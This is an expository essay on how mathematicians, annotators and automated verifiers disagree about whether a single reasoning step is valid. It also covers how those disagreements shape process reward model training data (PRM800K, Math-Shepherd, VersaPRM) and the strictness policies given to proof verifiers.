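Hanna and Larvor think it is too quick to conclude that mathematicians disagree about what validity means. Some participants may have read the argument hastily, and people tend to find an argument sound if they already believe its conclusion. Others may have read the text as instructions for building a valid proof themselves. In his 2016 talk *Mathematical proof*, Giaquinto likewise argued that the data do not rule out an objective standard. These are good objections to the philosophical conclusion, but they make little difference to labeling, because an annotator who silently fills a gap and one who refuses to fill it will return different labels even if they define validity the same way.

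The label would also depend on chance. If a project picked three of these 109 mathematicians at random and took a majority vote, it would label the argument valid about 17% of the time.

### Familiar and unfamiliar steps

In *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) asked 94 mathematicians to judge five arguments. *What do mathematicians mean by proof?* (Davies, Alcock and Jones, 2019) summarizes the results. More than 98% accepted each of two typical textbook proofs, and more than 98% rejected an argument that relied only on examples. But only 62% accepted a computer-assisted proof, and 39% accepted a proof that consisted of a picture. The participants knew that many colleagues might judge these last two differently.

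The two surveys are compatible if agreement depends more on how familiar a type of step is than on how advanced the mathematics is. The integral of 1/x is elementary, but textbooks don't usually derive it by letting an exponent approach −1, so readers have no settled convention about how much of that argument to write out. Davies and colleagues similarly interpret the survey by Weber and Czocher as evidence of consensus about typical proofs but differing views on marginal ones.

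It is less clear how much mathematical writing is borderline. The three arguments that produced near-total agreement were easy cases. In an earlier experiment by Matthew Inglis and Lara Alcock, described in *A summary of "Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs"*, 12 mathematicians judged six purported proofs in number theory. They agreed that three were invalid but disagreed about the other three, which were less obvious. With so few readers, some of the disagreement may have come from missed mistakes instead of different standards.

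Training in pure or applied mathematics doesn't explain all the variation. Inglis and Aberdein (2014), in *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, asked 112 mathematicians how well adjectives such as "rigorous", "precise" and "careful" described a short published proof of the Sylvester–Gallai theorem. One group of 51 gave the proof high marks for precision, while two other groups, totalling 61, gave it low marks. Hanna and Larvor report that neither research area nor career stage had a significant relationship with the ratings. However, 83% of the participants were pure mathematicians, so the survey could easily have missed a difference between pure and applied mathematicians.

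Mathematicians seem to agree more when they compare texts than when they judge them one at a time. *Mathematicians' assessments of the explanatory value of proofs* (Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports extremely high agreement among 38 mathematicians who compared how well several proofs of one proposition explained the result. Davies and colleagues had 29 mathematicians compare short written explanations of what "proof" means. The rankings from two randomly split groups of these judges had a typical correlation of 0.68.

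Both comparisons suggest that people can agree on an order while disagreeing about where to draw a line, although neither comparison was about validity. Two annotators might agree that step 7 has a weaker justification than step 3, but one might accept both steps and the other only step 3. If a project collects only yes-or-no labels, it won't record their agreement about the order.

### The same proof from a colleague and a student

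The same mathematician can also apply different standards to the same words. For *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* (2021), Davies, Miller and Infante interviewed nine research-active mathematicians at one American university about proofs for an introductory course. One proof shows that there are 100 consecutive whole numbers with no primes. It uses the numbers from 101! + 2 to 101! + 101, where 101! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 101. Any whole number j from 2 to 101 divides both 101! and itself, so it divides 101! + j, which therefore isn't prime.

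The interviewers prepared complete proofs of three statements and shortened versions that left out some details, such as the definition of a new variable. All nine mathematicians could follow the shortened proofs. When the interviewers said a colleague had presented these in a lecture, the mathematicians generally thought they were good. Five said the gaps were not much of a problem, and one of them thought such a gap was good in a textbook because it made students think.

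The interviewers then attributed the same texts to a student and asked for a mark out of ten. Most of the mathematicians became more critical. One said she would accept the shortened proof about consecutive numbers from a student of real analysis, a more advanced subject, but would find it less convincing from a student on the introductory course.

Every participant heard about the colleague first, so some of the change may have come from reading the text a second time. Being asked for a mark may also have encouraged them to look for faults. But some of the mathematicians said that the author's identity affected their judgment. One admitted assuming, before reading a colleague's proof, that it would be correct.

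An annotator can reasonably assume that a detail omitted by a colleague is routine, since that is the most likely reason for leaving it out. A student may have omitted the same detail because they didn't know it was needed, and a teacher's mark is partly a judgment of what the student understands. An annotator who wants to know only whether a theorem is true has less reason to consider why a detail was omitted.

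Other evidence about the effect of an author's reputation is mixed. In an experiment described by Weber and colleagues, 190 mathematicians rated how persuasive an argument was on a scale from 0 to 100. The half who were told that it came from a textbook by the well-known mathematician J. E. Littlewood rated it more than 17 points higher on average. However, that argument was not a deductive proof, and the effect disappeared when mathematicians rated deductive proofs, perhaps because those were relatively simple. In another survey of 54 mathematicians with experience as referees, 39% agreed that they were often very confident in a proof because they trusted its author, and 41% disagreed.

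Mathematicians sometimes judge higher-status proofs more strictly. Davies and colleagues cite a study by Lew and Mejía-Ramos in which mathematicians expected more rigor from textbook proofs than from student or blackboard proofs. They also cite Weber and Czocher's finding that mathematicians tolerate gaps less in a proof meant to establish a new result than in one from a recreational article.

Annotators of model-written solutions must decide, usually without guidance, what kind of author a language model resembles. The PhD students who labeled PRM800K may well have read a solution as a student's homework and expected it to spell out details that they would let a colleague omit. The referees for First Proof more often evaluate other researchers' work and may start with different expectations.

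### How habits become labels

A team influences its labels when it decides whom to hire, even if it never discusses standards of rigor. If the difference that Inglis and colleagues found holds more widely, hiring more applied mathematicians would increase the share of positive labels on the kind of argument used in that study. Teachers may also pass their standards on to students who later become annotators. Hanna and Larvor discuss two studies of inferences from graphs, one with students and one with mathematics professors.

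Both studies distinguished inferences that depend on a precisely drawn graph from those that would still hold if the graph were slightly distorted. For example, the graph of x − sin x appears to rise everywhere and to cross zero only at x = 0. The graph of (1 − 10⁻¹⁰⁰)x − sin x looks identical, but that function falls very slightly at zero and has two more roots, at about ±2.4 × 10⁻⁵⁰. It is therefore unsafe to conclude from the picture alone that x − sin x always rises. But if a separate argument has established this, one can safely read off the graph that the function crosses zero only once.

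Very few professors accepted inferences from a picture that depended on precise drawing, but slightly more than half accepted those that did not. The students showed a similar pattern, although the dominant view among mathematicians is that no inference from a picture belongs in a rigorous proof. The questions were about acceptable reasoning in a class, so the professors might have been stricter about a journal article. Even so, the label on a physics or mathematics solution that refers to a graph could depend on who taught the annotator.

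An annotator's training also affects which steps seem obvious. Hanna and Larvor mention a textbook proof that consists entirely of the words "diagram chase". Readers trained in category theory take this as an instruction to follow the arrows in a diagram and check that different routes give the same result, but most other readers would find no argument in it. PRM800K's 30-second limit reduces this variation only among annotators who can verify similar steps at similar speeds.

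Less training does not always make an annotator stricter. Inglis and Alcock tracked the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 undergraduates as they read proofs. The mathematicians moved their gaze between consecutive lines about 50% more often, and they were more likely to look back and forth where a line needed an unstated reason. The undergraduates spent 55% of their time on formulas, compared with 45% for the mathematicians, and were worse at recognizing invalid proofs. A novice may therefore accept a gap without noticing it, while a specialist accepts the same gap after filling it in. Both would give the step the same positive label, though only the specialist would have checked it.

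A reference solution can bring its writer's background into the labels, even if the writer never labels a step. Suppose an official solution to the calculus problem exchanges the limit and the integral without comment. An annotator who consults it has a good reason to accept the same omission in a model's solution. If another model exchanges a limit and an infinite sum, the annotator has no such precedent and may mark the step wrong, even though this exchange may need no more justification than the first.

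Entry tests bring annotators closer to a shared standard, but may exclude people whose mathematics is sound. PRM800K's test had 30 questions and a pass mark of 75%. If eight questions depended on small gaps that the researchers rejected, an applicant who accepted those gaps but made no mathematical mistakes would score 73% and fail. An applicant who shared the researchers' standard but got seven questions wrong through carelessness would score 77% and pass.

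Later rounds of review, such as those for *Hard2Verify*, can correct real mistakes, but the same process also removes differences in standards. If the people who find gaps are also more confident, as in the survey by Inglis and colleagues, they may win more of the arguments between reviewers, which would make the final labels stricter than the average initial judgment. Consistent labels make a model easier to train, and a team that has written down its standard is entitled to enforce it. But high agreement after review doesn't show that a second team with different training would have produced the same labels.

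Researchers could measure the effect of annotators' training directly by asking pure mathematicians, applied mathematicians and physicists to label the same steps under the same instructions, and saving their labels before any discussion. They would need to compare which steps each group rejects as well as how many, because two groups could each reject 20% of the steps without rejecting any of the same ones. They would also need to ask for reasons, since one annotator may think a step is false while another only wants more explanation.

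### Sixteen proofs out of 39

A team can also handle disagreement by leaving out the disputed cases. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) did this when they built FirstProofGradingBench from the 39 solutions that referees had graded in First Proof's second round. On the advice of First Proof's organizers, they discarded all the solutions from one of the four AI systems because each contained many errors. They kept a remaining solution only if the referees all thought it needed major revisions or all thought it was essentially flawless. This left 16 solutions, 13 flawed and 3 correct.

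Discarding one system would have left 29 or 30 solutions, so the agreement rule removed 13 or 14, almost half. The referees presumably disagreed about some of these. The rule as described also excludes any solution that every referee rated as needing minor revisions, such as ProofCouncil's partial answer to Problem 3. Since that grade covered easily repaired gaps, the benchmark lacks most cases where a verifier would have to decide whether a small gap is acceptable.

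The calculus survey gives an estimate of how much such a filter conceals. Three mathematicians chosen at random from the 109 would all agree about 41% of the time, and in about 96% of those cases they would judge the argument invalid. If a benchmark kept only unanimous verdicts, an argument that 27% of mathematicians accepted would appear to have almost no support.

For each of the 16 solutions, the team gave all the referees' reports to GPT-5.5, which merged repeated objections and matched each one to a passage in the solution. The resulting list has 24 errors. One is an incorrect and imprecise definition. Another is a sentence that asserts a relation "without calculation or argument". This objection is about missing justification and does not show that the relation is false. Both kinds of fault count equally in the scores.

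Barkallah and colleagues treat the referees' list of objections as complete, so a verifier loses precision if it raises one that is not on the list. They don't treat their benchmark of published papers this way, since it contains only the errors that authors disclosed. But a referee who has found a fatal flaw in a proof has little reason to also record every minor gap, so a verifier with a stricter standard than the referees could lose precision for correct objections.

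The team's own method rewrites a proof as separate blocks, each with its premises and conclusion, and checks them one at a time. In a single run it found 66% of the listed errors, and 77% of its objections matched the list. When the same model checked the original proof directly, it found 54% of the errors, and 76% of its objections matched. The list has only 24 errors, so the two methods differ by about three. The comparison is useful evidence about clear failures, and filtering out disputed solutions made the correct answers more reliable. But it provides little evidence about how either method would treat solutions on which the referees disagreed.

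### When a wrong solution outscores a correct one

If a dataset keeps the disagreements, they affect the reward model trained on it. Suppose half the annotators reject steps that are true but unexplained, and the other half accept them. A common training method gives the model a penalty of −ln p when an annotator marks a step correct and −ln(1 − p) when an annotator marks it incorrect, where p is the model's score for the step. If a fraction q of the annotators accept such steps, the average penalty is

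−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

This is lowest at p = q. When the annotators are evenly divided, the model learns to give these steps a score of about 0.5, even though all of them are true.

Suppose two solutions have ten steps each. The correct one has five unexplained steps that score 0.5 each, and the wrong one has a single plain error that scores 0.1. Every other step scores 1.

| How the system combines the scores | Correct solution | Wrong solution | Solution it chooses |
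|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply them | 0.03 | 0.10 | Wrong |
| Take the average | 0.75 | 0.91 | Wrong |
| Take the minimum | 0.50 | 0.10 | Correct |

Multiplying the step scores, as Lightman and colleagues did, would favor the wrong solution even if the correct one had only four unexplained steps, because 0.5⁴ is about 0.06. If only 27% of annotators accepted such steps, as with the calculus proof, two of them would be enough, because 0.27² is about 0.07.

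The product is too low because it treats doubts about the five steps as independent, but in this example the same annotators object to every step. A randomly chosen annotator would accept either all five steps or none of them, so the chance of accepting the whole solution is 0.5, which is also the minimum score. If each annotator had an independent 50% chance of rejecting each unexplained step, the chance of accepting the whole solution would be about 0.03, and the product would be right. The average label on each step is the same in both cases, so the model can't use it to distinguish them.

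Taking the minimum can also fail. Suppose another wrong solution contains a subtle error that 60% of annotators miss, so the model gives that step 0.6. The minimum rule would prefer this solution to the correct one, whose lowest score is 0.5 because annotators disagreed about how much explanation a true step needs. Separate labels for truth and explanation would let a model learn to distinguish a false step from a true one that needs more explanation, provided that enough annotators could recognize the error.

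## Attempts to use one standard of step validity across domains

Annotators in the five domains need answers to the same four questions, and practice differs on every one of them.

| Domain | What a step may use without proof | Tolerable gap | How people settle a disputed label | Steps after an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | Known theorems whose conditions hold | What an annotator can check in about 30 seconds (PRM800K) or with any amount of work (*Hard2Verify*) | Further rounds of review | Unlabeled, or wrong if they depend on the error |
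| Research mathematics | Published results, accurately cited | What a competent specialist could repair without another review | A panel of specialists, or a proof checker | Depends on how much of the argument a repair would save |
| Physics | Established laws within their range | An error too small to matter for the question | An error estimate, a known case or a measurement | Often ignored, although the error may shrink |
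| Programming | Documented behavior of the language and its libraries | Whatever the specification leaves open | Tests, or a proof that the code meets the specification | Judged afresh once someone repairs the program |
| Informal argument | What the audience or the court record already accepts | A premise the speaker need not defend unless challenged | Critical questions and a standard of proof | Open to revision when new evidence arrives |

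A tolerable gap in a step might be thirty seconds of checking left to the reader, a 1% error in a pendulum's period, or an undefended premise about an expert's honesty. These gaps have no common unit, so no single cutoff on a verifier's score corresponds to all three. Researchers have tried to avoid the problem by requiring formal proof, by rewarding success instead of validity, by training one model on many subjects, and by telling the verifier which standard to apply.

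### Formal proof for every step

A proof checker such as Lean requires a complete formal derivation, so two people who run it on the same file get the same verdict.

Nie and colleagues describe two AI-assisted proofs from 2026 that illustrate what formalization would settle and what it would leave open. One proves the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for more than 50 years. Human readers and 12 rounds of review by AI models missed a mistake in an earlier version, but the team's own verifier then found it. A complete formal version would have exposed any false inference in the argument.

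The other proof concerns a relation in the Langlands program, a network of conjectures that links number theory and geometry. Shurui Liu and Zeyu Wang had already proved the relation under some extra assumptions and for curves of every genus except one. An AI system then found a proof without those restrictions, and experts confirmed it without a proof checker. If someone now wrote the theorem in Lean and included one of the old assumptions by mistake, Lean would accept a proof of the weaker result. Every step would deserve a positive label, but the part that had been open would still lack a formal proof. A reader would have to know which theorem was intended to notice this.

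Translation also takes a lot of work. Barkallah and colleagues point out that formal libraries lack much of what modern research needs, and that experts can take months or years to formalize a research result, even with AI assistance. AI is reducing the work required, as it has for verified code.

For simple problems, formal tools can produce labels quickly and without human annotators. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, used them to train reward models, with a method they call FoVer. In their example, the premises are "A implies B", "B implies C" and A, and the task is to derive C. A model writes two steps:

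1. From "A implies B" and A, conclude B.
2. From B and "A implies B", conclude C.

Z3, an automated logic solver, checks each step by searching for a case in which the cited premises are true and the conclusion is false. It finds none for step 1 but finds one for step 2, with B true and C false, so step 2 gets a negative label.

Yet C does follow from the original premises, and step 2 would have been valid if it had cited "B implies C". Many human annotators would probably call this a slip in the citation. If Z3 tested the conclusion against all the premises instead, it would accept step 2, but it would also accept a one-line solution that jumped straight to C. So the developer still has to decide what a step may use. A similar issue arises in Isabelle, a proof assistant that Kamoi and colleagues also used. Its users can ask automated tools to fill in a step, so how large a gap is allowed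 can depend on how strong those tools are and how long they may run.

The team labeled 40,000 steps in this way, half from logic puzzles and half from formal proofs about grade-school word problems. Half of the steps were wrong. They trained two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on these labels and tested the models on solutions in ordinary language.

| Test | Llama, before and after | Qwen, before and after |
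|---|---|---|
| Telling correct steps from wrong ones in ProcessBench | 67.4 → 77.3 | 75.9 → 85.8 |
| Choosing among seven solutions, mathematics | 53.0 → 54.7 | 64.8 → 66.2 |
| Choosing among seven solutions, logic | 48.9 → 50.6 | 54.2 → 56.6 |

The first row gives the percent chance that the model scores a random correct step above a random wrong one, so guessing would give 50. The other rows give the percentage of chosen solutions with the right final answer. Training on formal labels clearly improved the models' judgment of informal steps but helped much less in choosing solutions, and on a few benchmarks the trained model did slightly worse.

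Kamoi and colleagues also report gains on tasks unlike the training data, such as judging whether one sentence implies another. *VeriBound* (2026), a follow-up study, notes that they give no theoretical explanation for why the training carries over. The models may have learned to compare a conclusion carefully with its premises, which would help in any domain. They may also have learned to require more explicit derivations, which would hurt performance wherever readers accept routine gaps.

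ProcessBench is not well suited to distinguishing between these explanations. According to Kamoi and colleagues, ProcessBench discarded 30% of the annotated solutions because annotators disagreed too much. Careful people probably apply different standards to some of those solutions. A better test would be whether FoVer's training makes a model reject more harmless omissions.

Outside mathematics, a formal label depends on premises that someone has to supply. A checker would reject the pendulum step "sin θ = θ" but could accept a bound on the difference. Whoever writes the formal statement has to specify how large a difference the question allows. The medical examiner's testimony would need the extra premise that a reported match is real, which a checker cannot assess.

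### Scoring a step by its chance of success

A developer who has an answer key can avoid defining validity altogether. Math-Shepherd, a method published in 2024, made this approach popular. To label a step, a program gives a language model the problem and the solution up to that step, and has the model finish the solution n times. The step's score is

q = (1/n) × Σ 1[aᵢ = a*]

where aᵢ is the final answer of continuation i, a* is the correct answer, and 1[…] equals 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. If six of eight continuations end correctly, q is 0.75. Hard estimation, the variant that Dai and colleagues used for unfinished programs, gives the step a 1 if at least one continuation succeeds and a 0 if none does.

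The formula is the same in every subject with checkable answers. In physics, it has an advantage over reading each line literally. If a question about a pendulum at 20 degrees accepts answers within 5%, continuations that use sin θ ≈ θ will count as successes, but if the question concerns 90 degrees, continuations that keep the approximation will fail. The answer key's tolerance determines whether the approximation is acceptable, which an annotator would otherwise judge by comparing the error with the purpose of the calculation.

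Continuation-based labels depend on what the model does after the step. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, give an example where the task is to find the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10,101. The solution correctly divides by 3 and then by 7, which leaves 481, but then treats 481 as prime and answers 3 + 481 = 484. Since 481 = 13 × 37, the largest prime factor is 37 and the correct answer is 40. A reward model trained on continuation-based labels gave the false step 88.9 out of 100.

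Labels of this kind can teach a model to make such a mistake. Suppose a language model that continues from the false claim about 481 finds the factor 13 in only one attempt out of ten. The chance that at least one of eight independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, so hard estimation would label the false step correct more often than not. A correct step in a problem that the model finishes only one time in ten would also be labeled correct 57% of the time and incorrect 43% of the time.

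Xie and colleagues also found an example of the opposite mistake, in which the same reward model gave a score of only 40.3 to a correct conversion of 212 in base 3 to 23 in base 10.

To see how common such mismatches are, the team compared hard-estimation labels with the human labels in PRM800K. The two agreed on 61.0% to 66.5% of steps, depending on which of seven models wrote the continuations. Using a stronger model did not necessarily increase agreement. Labels from a general Qwen model with 32 billion parameters matched the human labels on 63.1% of steps, compared with 65.5% for a mathematical model with 1.5 billion. A stronger model fails less often after a correct step, but it may also recover more often from a wrong one.

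The paper treats these mismatches as noise in the automatic labels. Some may instead reflect different standards, because OpenAI's annotators also rejected true steps that were hard to check. Xie and colleagues argue that a step's correctness is intrinsic and shouldn't depend on the model that continues from it. They are right about whether a step is true, but not about how much justification it needs.

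To correct the labels, the team first had a language model read the successful continuations. A continuation that reached the right answer only by correcting the step in question no longer counted as evidence for that step. Agreement with the human labels rose to between 66.7% and 71.0%. The team then trained a reward model on the corrected labels and repeatedly replaced labels that differed strongly from the model's predictions. The reward model's average F1 score on ProcessBench rose from 30.4 with the original labels to 57.4 with both changes.

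The effect on final answers was smaller. When the reward model trained on the original labels chose among eight solutions written by a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it was right 71.5% of the time, averaged over four benchmarks. Taking the Qwen model's single most likely solution did better, at 72.7%. The improved reward model reached 75.9%, almost the same as a majority vote among the eight solutions (75.8%).

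*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, reports that automatically generated step labels can be less reliable than human annotation or the judgments of language models. It notes that keeping only the labels on which different methods agree can improve reliability. This filtering also discards many steps that are valid but unsuccessful or successful but invalid, so the remaining training data contains fewer examples of either kind.

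More sampling does not help when reaching the right answer is the wrong test of a step. Bohr's false assumption about the hydrogen atom leads to the measured energy levels every time, so a step that uses it would score 1. Research proofs and lawyers' briefs have no separate final answer to match. Every attempt at a proof ends with the theorem the author set out to prove, and a brief ends with the conclusion the client chose before the lawyer wrote the argument.

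### One reward model for many subjects

In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first measured how much reward models trained on mathematics helped in other subjects. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a college-level test in 14 subjects, and had a small Llama model write 16 solutions to each. A plain majority vote selects the most common answer, while a weighted vote counts each solution in proportion to its lowest step score.

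| Subject | Majority vote, % correct | Change with Math-Shepherd | Change with Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.40 | +1.73 | +4.80 |
| Physics | 58.53 | +3.34 | +2.94 |
| Chemistry | 58.67 | +1.46 | +2.00 |
| Biology | 75.38 | 0.00 | +0.31 |
| Law | 35.93 | +1.31 | +0.35 |
| History | 49.20 | +0.67 | +0.20 |
| Philosophy | 44.83 | −0.13 | +0.34 |

The gains nearly vanish in subjects with little calculation. With about 150 questions per subject, a change of 0.3 points is less than half a question. These reward models may have lacked the relevant facts, or they may have applied a mathematician's standard to legal and historical reasoning. The results in the table are consistent with either explanation.

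Zeng and colleagues then built a training set that covers all 14 subjects. They used the small Llama model to write 16 solutions to each of 5,750 questions, and a larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, to look for the first wrong step in each solution. They labeled the wrong step −1 and every step before it 1, and discarded the steps after it. After they removed overlong or unreadable solutions, 84,098 remained, of which Llama-3.1-70B classified 36,935 as free of errors. They used this data to retrain a reward model already specialized in mathematics.

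The resulting model, VersaPRM, improved on the majority vote across the subjects. In law, the team's main example, it gained 7.9 points, or roughly 11 of the 145 questions, compared with 1.3 points for Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM. The table lists a gain of only 0.35 points for Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM in law, so the main comparison presumably used different settings. By either figure, data from many subjects helped far more in law than data from mathematics alone.

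The source of VersaPRM's standard is harder to identify. A Llama model labeled the steps, following instructions that defined good, okay and bad steps in terms adapted from Lightman and colleagues' work on competition mathematics. A bad step was incorrect, unverifiable or irrelevant. PRM800K's 30-second test of verifiability has no obvious equivalent for a claim about what a legislature intended, so the Llama model had to rely on a test derived from its own training.

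One example is the step "The buyer agreed orally to purchase the land, so the contract is unenforceable." American law generally requires contracts to buy land to be in writing, but it makes exceptions, for instance when the buyer has already moved in and made improvements. A strict annotator would want the solution to rule out the exceptions, while a lenient one would accept the general rule until someone gave a reason to doubt it. Llama-3.1-70B was also given the correct answer to each question, so it could easily judge the step by that answer and probably accepted it if the answer was "unenforceable".

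Zeng and colleagues examined how much the instructions mattered. They checked 30 solutions that the labeler had passed and agreed with 83% of its verdicts, then checked 60 in which it had found an error and agreed with 70%. From this they estimated that about 75% of the whole dataset was labeled correctly. When they repeated the labeling without the definitions and the answers, agreement fell from 83% to 7% on the first group, but only from 70% to 62% on the second. Without this help, the labeler apparently found errors in almost every solution. Because the definitions and the answers were removed together, the experiment doesn't show which of them had kept the labeler from being too strict.

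Other projects use one procedure across subjects but write a separate standard for each. In *SPARE*, Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych have a language model compare each step with a reference solution, explain its verdict and name the type of error. They apply this method to two sets of mathematics problems, one set of questions that require combining several facts, and one set of puzzles about the positions of objects. Each dataset has its own guidelines and worked examples, from 6 examples for the spatial puzzles to 56 for the harder mathematics. When used to choose among 20 solutions, reward models trained on these labels beat models trained only on final answers by 2.0 points on the spatial puzzles and by 0.1 to 0.5 points on the other three datasets.

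*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* gives every problem its own standard. For 16,000 mathematics problems, GPT-5 compared correct and flawed solutions and wrote a checklist of steps to reward, mistakes to penalize and optional insights that earn a bonus. A judge then matched each item to a step. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way was 3.57 points more accurate on average than one that received a single checklist score for each response. The same training procedure also worked for code, where it gave the best results on three of four benchmarks, although each checklist still covered only one problem.

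One negative result suggests that a shared notion of validity wouldn't be enough to make step rewards general. Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, studied two kinds of puzzle in which the text contains every premise. In one kind, based on linear algebra, the model works out the price of a dish through a chain of steps. For example, if a crab cake costs 17 dollars and two crab cakes cost 286 dollars less than eight bowls of ramen, then a bowl of ramen costs 40 dollars. In the other kind, the model decides whether a conclusion follows from statements such as "If Paul forgot his homework, then Rachel joined a late tutorial." Both kinds have the same standard of rigor, because a step is valid only if the premises guarantee it.

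The team tried many ways of rewarding individual steps. They divided solutions at sentences, line breaks or explicit tags, and scored the pieces with a language model, with rules that matched intermediate values, or with measures of the model's uncertainty. None of these gave a useful training signal for either kind of puzzle. Even when a reward looked plausible, it was highly specific to one task. For example, a rule that compares the price of ramen with a stored value of 40 can't score an intermediate implication, which has no price.

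The experiments used three small models, with between 0.6 billion and 3 billion parameters, so larger ones might have learned more from the same rewards. Liu and colleagues could say exactly which steps were valid but did not find a reward that helped the models produce them, so their difficulty was not a disagreement about rigor.

### Telling the verifier which standard to apply

A developer can also keep the verifier and change its instructions. Nie and colleagues do this with a system that separates the search for errors from the judgment of how serious they are. One part divides a solution into smaller pieces and lists everything that might be wrong with each. Another part, the validator, judges each possible error 16 times, classifying it each time as unreal, minor or substantial. The system rejects the solution if the validator classifies any single error as substantial in enough of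 those 16 judgments.

The validator's instructions include a short policy that depends on the dataset. Olympiad-style proofs in *Hard2Verify*, whose labels the team had audited, must be rigorous contest solutions. For research proofs, which the team took from the First Proof project, an expert-level sketch is enough.

| Flaw in the solution | Olympiad policy | Research policy |
|---|---|---|
| A routine detail is missing | Minor | Minor |
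| A hard lemma has a coherent outline but no full proof | Substantial | Minor, unless the validator finds that the outline fails |
| A needed, nontrivial argument contains a correctable mistake | Substantial | Minor, if the core proof survives the correction |
| A required case is missing altogether | Substantial | Substantial |

The policies differ most clearly on the unproved lemma. The olympiad policy makes the author responsible for the missing argument. The research policy treats the gap as minor, even if the missing argument is nontrivial and a reader could not readily supply it. Under the research policy, a validator must identify a specific error to reject the proof and can't reject it only for lack of rigor.

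The research policy is more lenient than the olympiad policy but harder to apply well. For example, a proof might claim "by density" that the Fourier series of every continuous function converges everywhere, which is false. Under the olympiad policy, a validator could reject the step because a nontrivial argument is missing, without knowing that the claim is false. Under the research policy, the validator would need to notice that the approximation argument fails or recall du Bois-Reymond's counterexample. A weak validator would miss the error and call the gap minor.

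The research policy is also less strict than the rule for First Proof's referees, who had to be confident that a competent mathematician could repair a gap. People assigned the validity labels for Nie and colleagues' 94 research proofs. If some of them used the referees' rule, a validator that followed the written policy exactly would lose points for accepting proofs they had rejected.

The leniency fits the system's purpose of reducing the number of proofs experts have to read while losing as few valid ones as possible. The validator is told that wrongly failing a proof is worse than missing an error. But the error finder is told to report any step that the proof depends on and that a competent reader couldn't complete by standard methods, and to lean toward reporting when the justification is clearly missing. On research proofs, the validator then has to dismiss some of the gaps that the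 error finder was told to report.

Using OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and a cutoff that wrongly rejected at most 5% of valid solutions, the system rejected 84.7% of the invalid olympiad proofs and 58.0% of the invalid research proofs. Asking the same model 16 times for a verdict on the whole solution caught 69.2% and 35.9%, respectively. After the validator was trained on alleged errors from contest-style problems, with the policy for each source in the prompt, rejections of invalid research proofs rose from 58.0% to 62.3%, although the training had included no research proofs. Some skill in judging alleged errors therefore seems to carry over when the instructions change.

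These figures don't isolate the effect of the policy, because each dataset had one fixed policy that every method in the comparison used. The difference between 84.7% and 58.0% could come from the policy, from harder and longer proofs, or from how people assigned the labels.

The right policy also depends on how the verdict will be used. Nie and colleagues used their system to review 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI and found nontrivial mistakes in every one. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions all held after revision. If the corrections left the core proofs unchanged, the research policy would count the mistakes as minor and pass all 11 papers. That would be reasonable for someone who wants to know whether the theorems are true, but an editor preparing the papers for publication would need the list of mistakes.

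Barkallah and colleagues separate the search for errors from the choice of standard more completely. Their block-by-block method, Pseudo-Formalization, borrows the structure of a formal proof but keeps its contents in ordinary language:

1. A language model rewrites the proof as blocks and records which other blocks each one relies on.
2. The model checks each block separately, assuming that the blocks it relies on are correct, and describes any error it finds.
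3. A further call to the model, the calibrator, receives all the error descriptions and a description in words of how strict to be. It then gives a verdict on the whole proof.
4. The system repeats the process several times and accepts the proof only if every run accepts it.

In an example from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, one block shows that a set S cannot contain both a number d and its negative. A later block treats this as meaning that all nonzero numbers in S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second, so the inference is invalid. Writing out each block's premises makes this change easy to see, and the inference should count as an error at every strictness setting.

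Barkallah and colleagues suggest that an author about to publish a paper may want to hear about every typo, harmless ambiguity and small omission, while other users may not. The calibrator works from a list of errors the model has already found, so a user can change the standard without searching the proof again.

The number of runs also affects strictness, but much more crudely. If each run has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a particular valid proof, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of eight runs rejects it is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. More runs also catch more real errors. But a sentence to the calibrator can specify, for example, that omitted calculations are acceptable and omitted cases are not, which adding runs cannot do.

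Written policies still leave part of the standard to the verifier's judgment. Nie and colleagues' olympiad policy allows proofs to omit "routine details that a competent reader can readily supply", so the validator must decide who counts as competent and what such a reader finds routine. Both teams also wrote their instructions for mathematical proofs. Contracts for code and evidence-based criteria for medicine give verifiers comparable guidance, but verifiers check different things in each field, and rewording "routine" would not convert one standard into another.

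Barkallah and colleagues' main comparisons vary the method and the number of runs but not the description of strictness, so they don't isolate the effect of changing the standard either. Their design would make it fairly easy to test this by giving the calibrator the same list of errors twice, once with an olympiad grader's standard and once with a journal referee's. Repeating each condition several times would show how many of the changed verdicts were due to chance.
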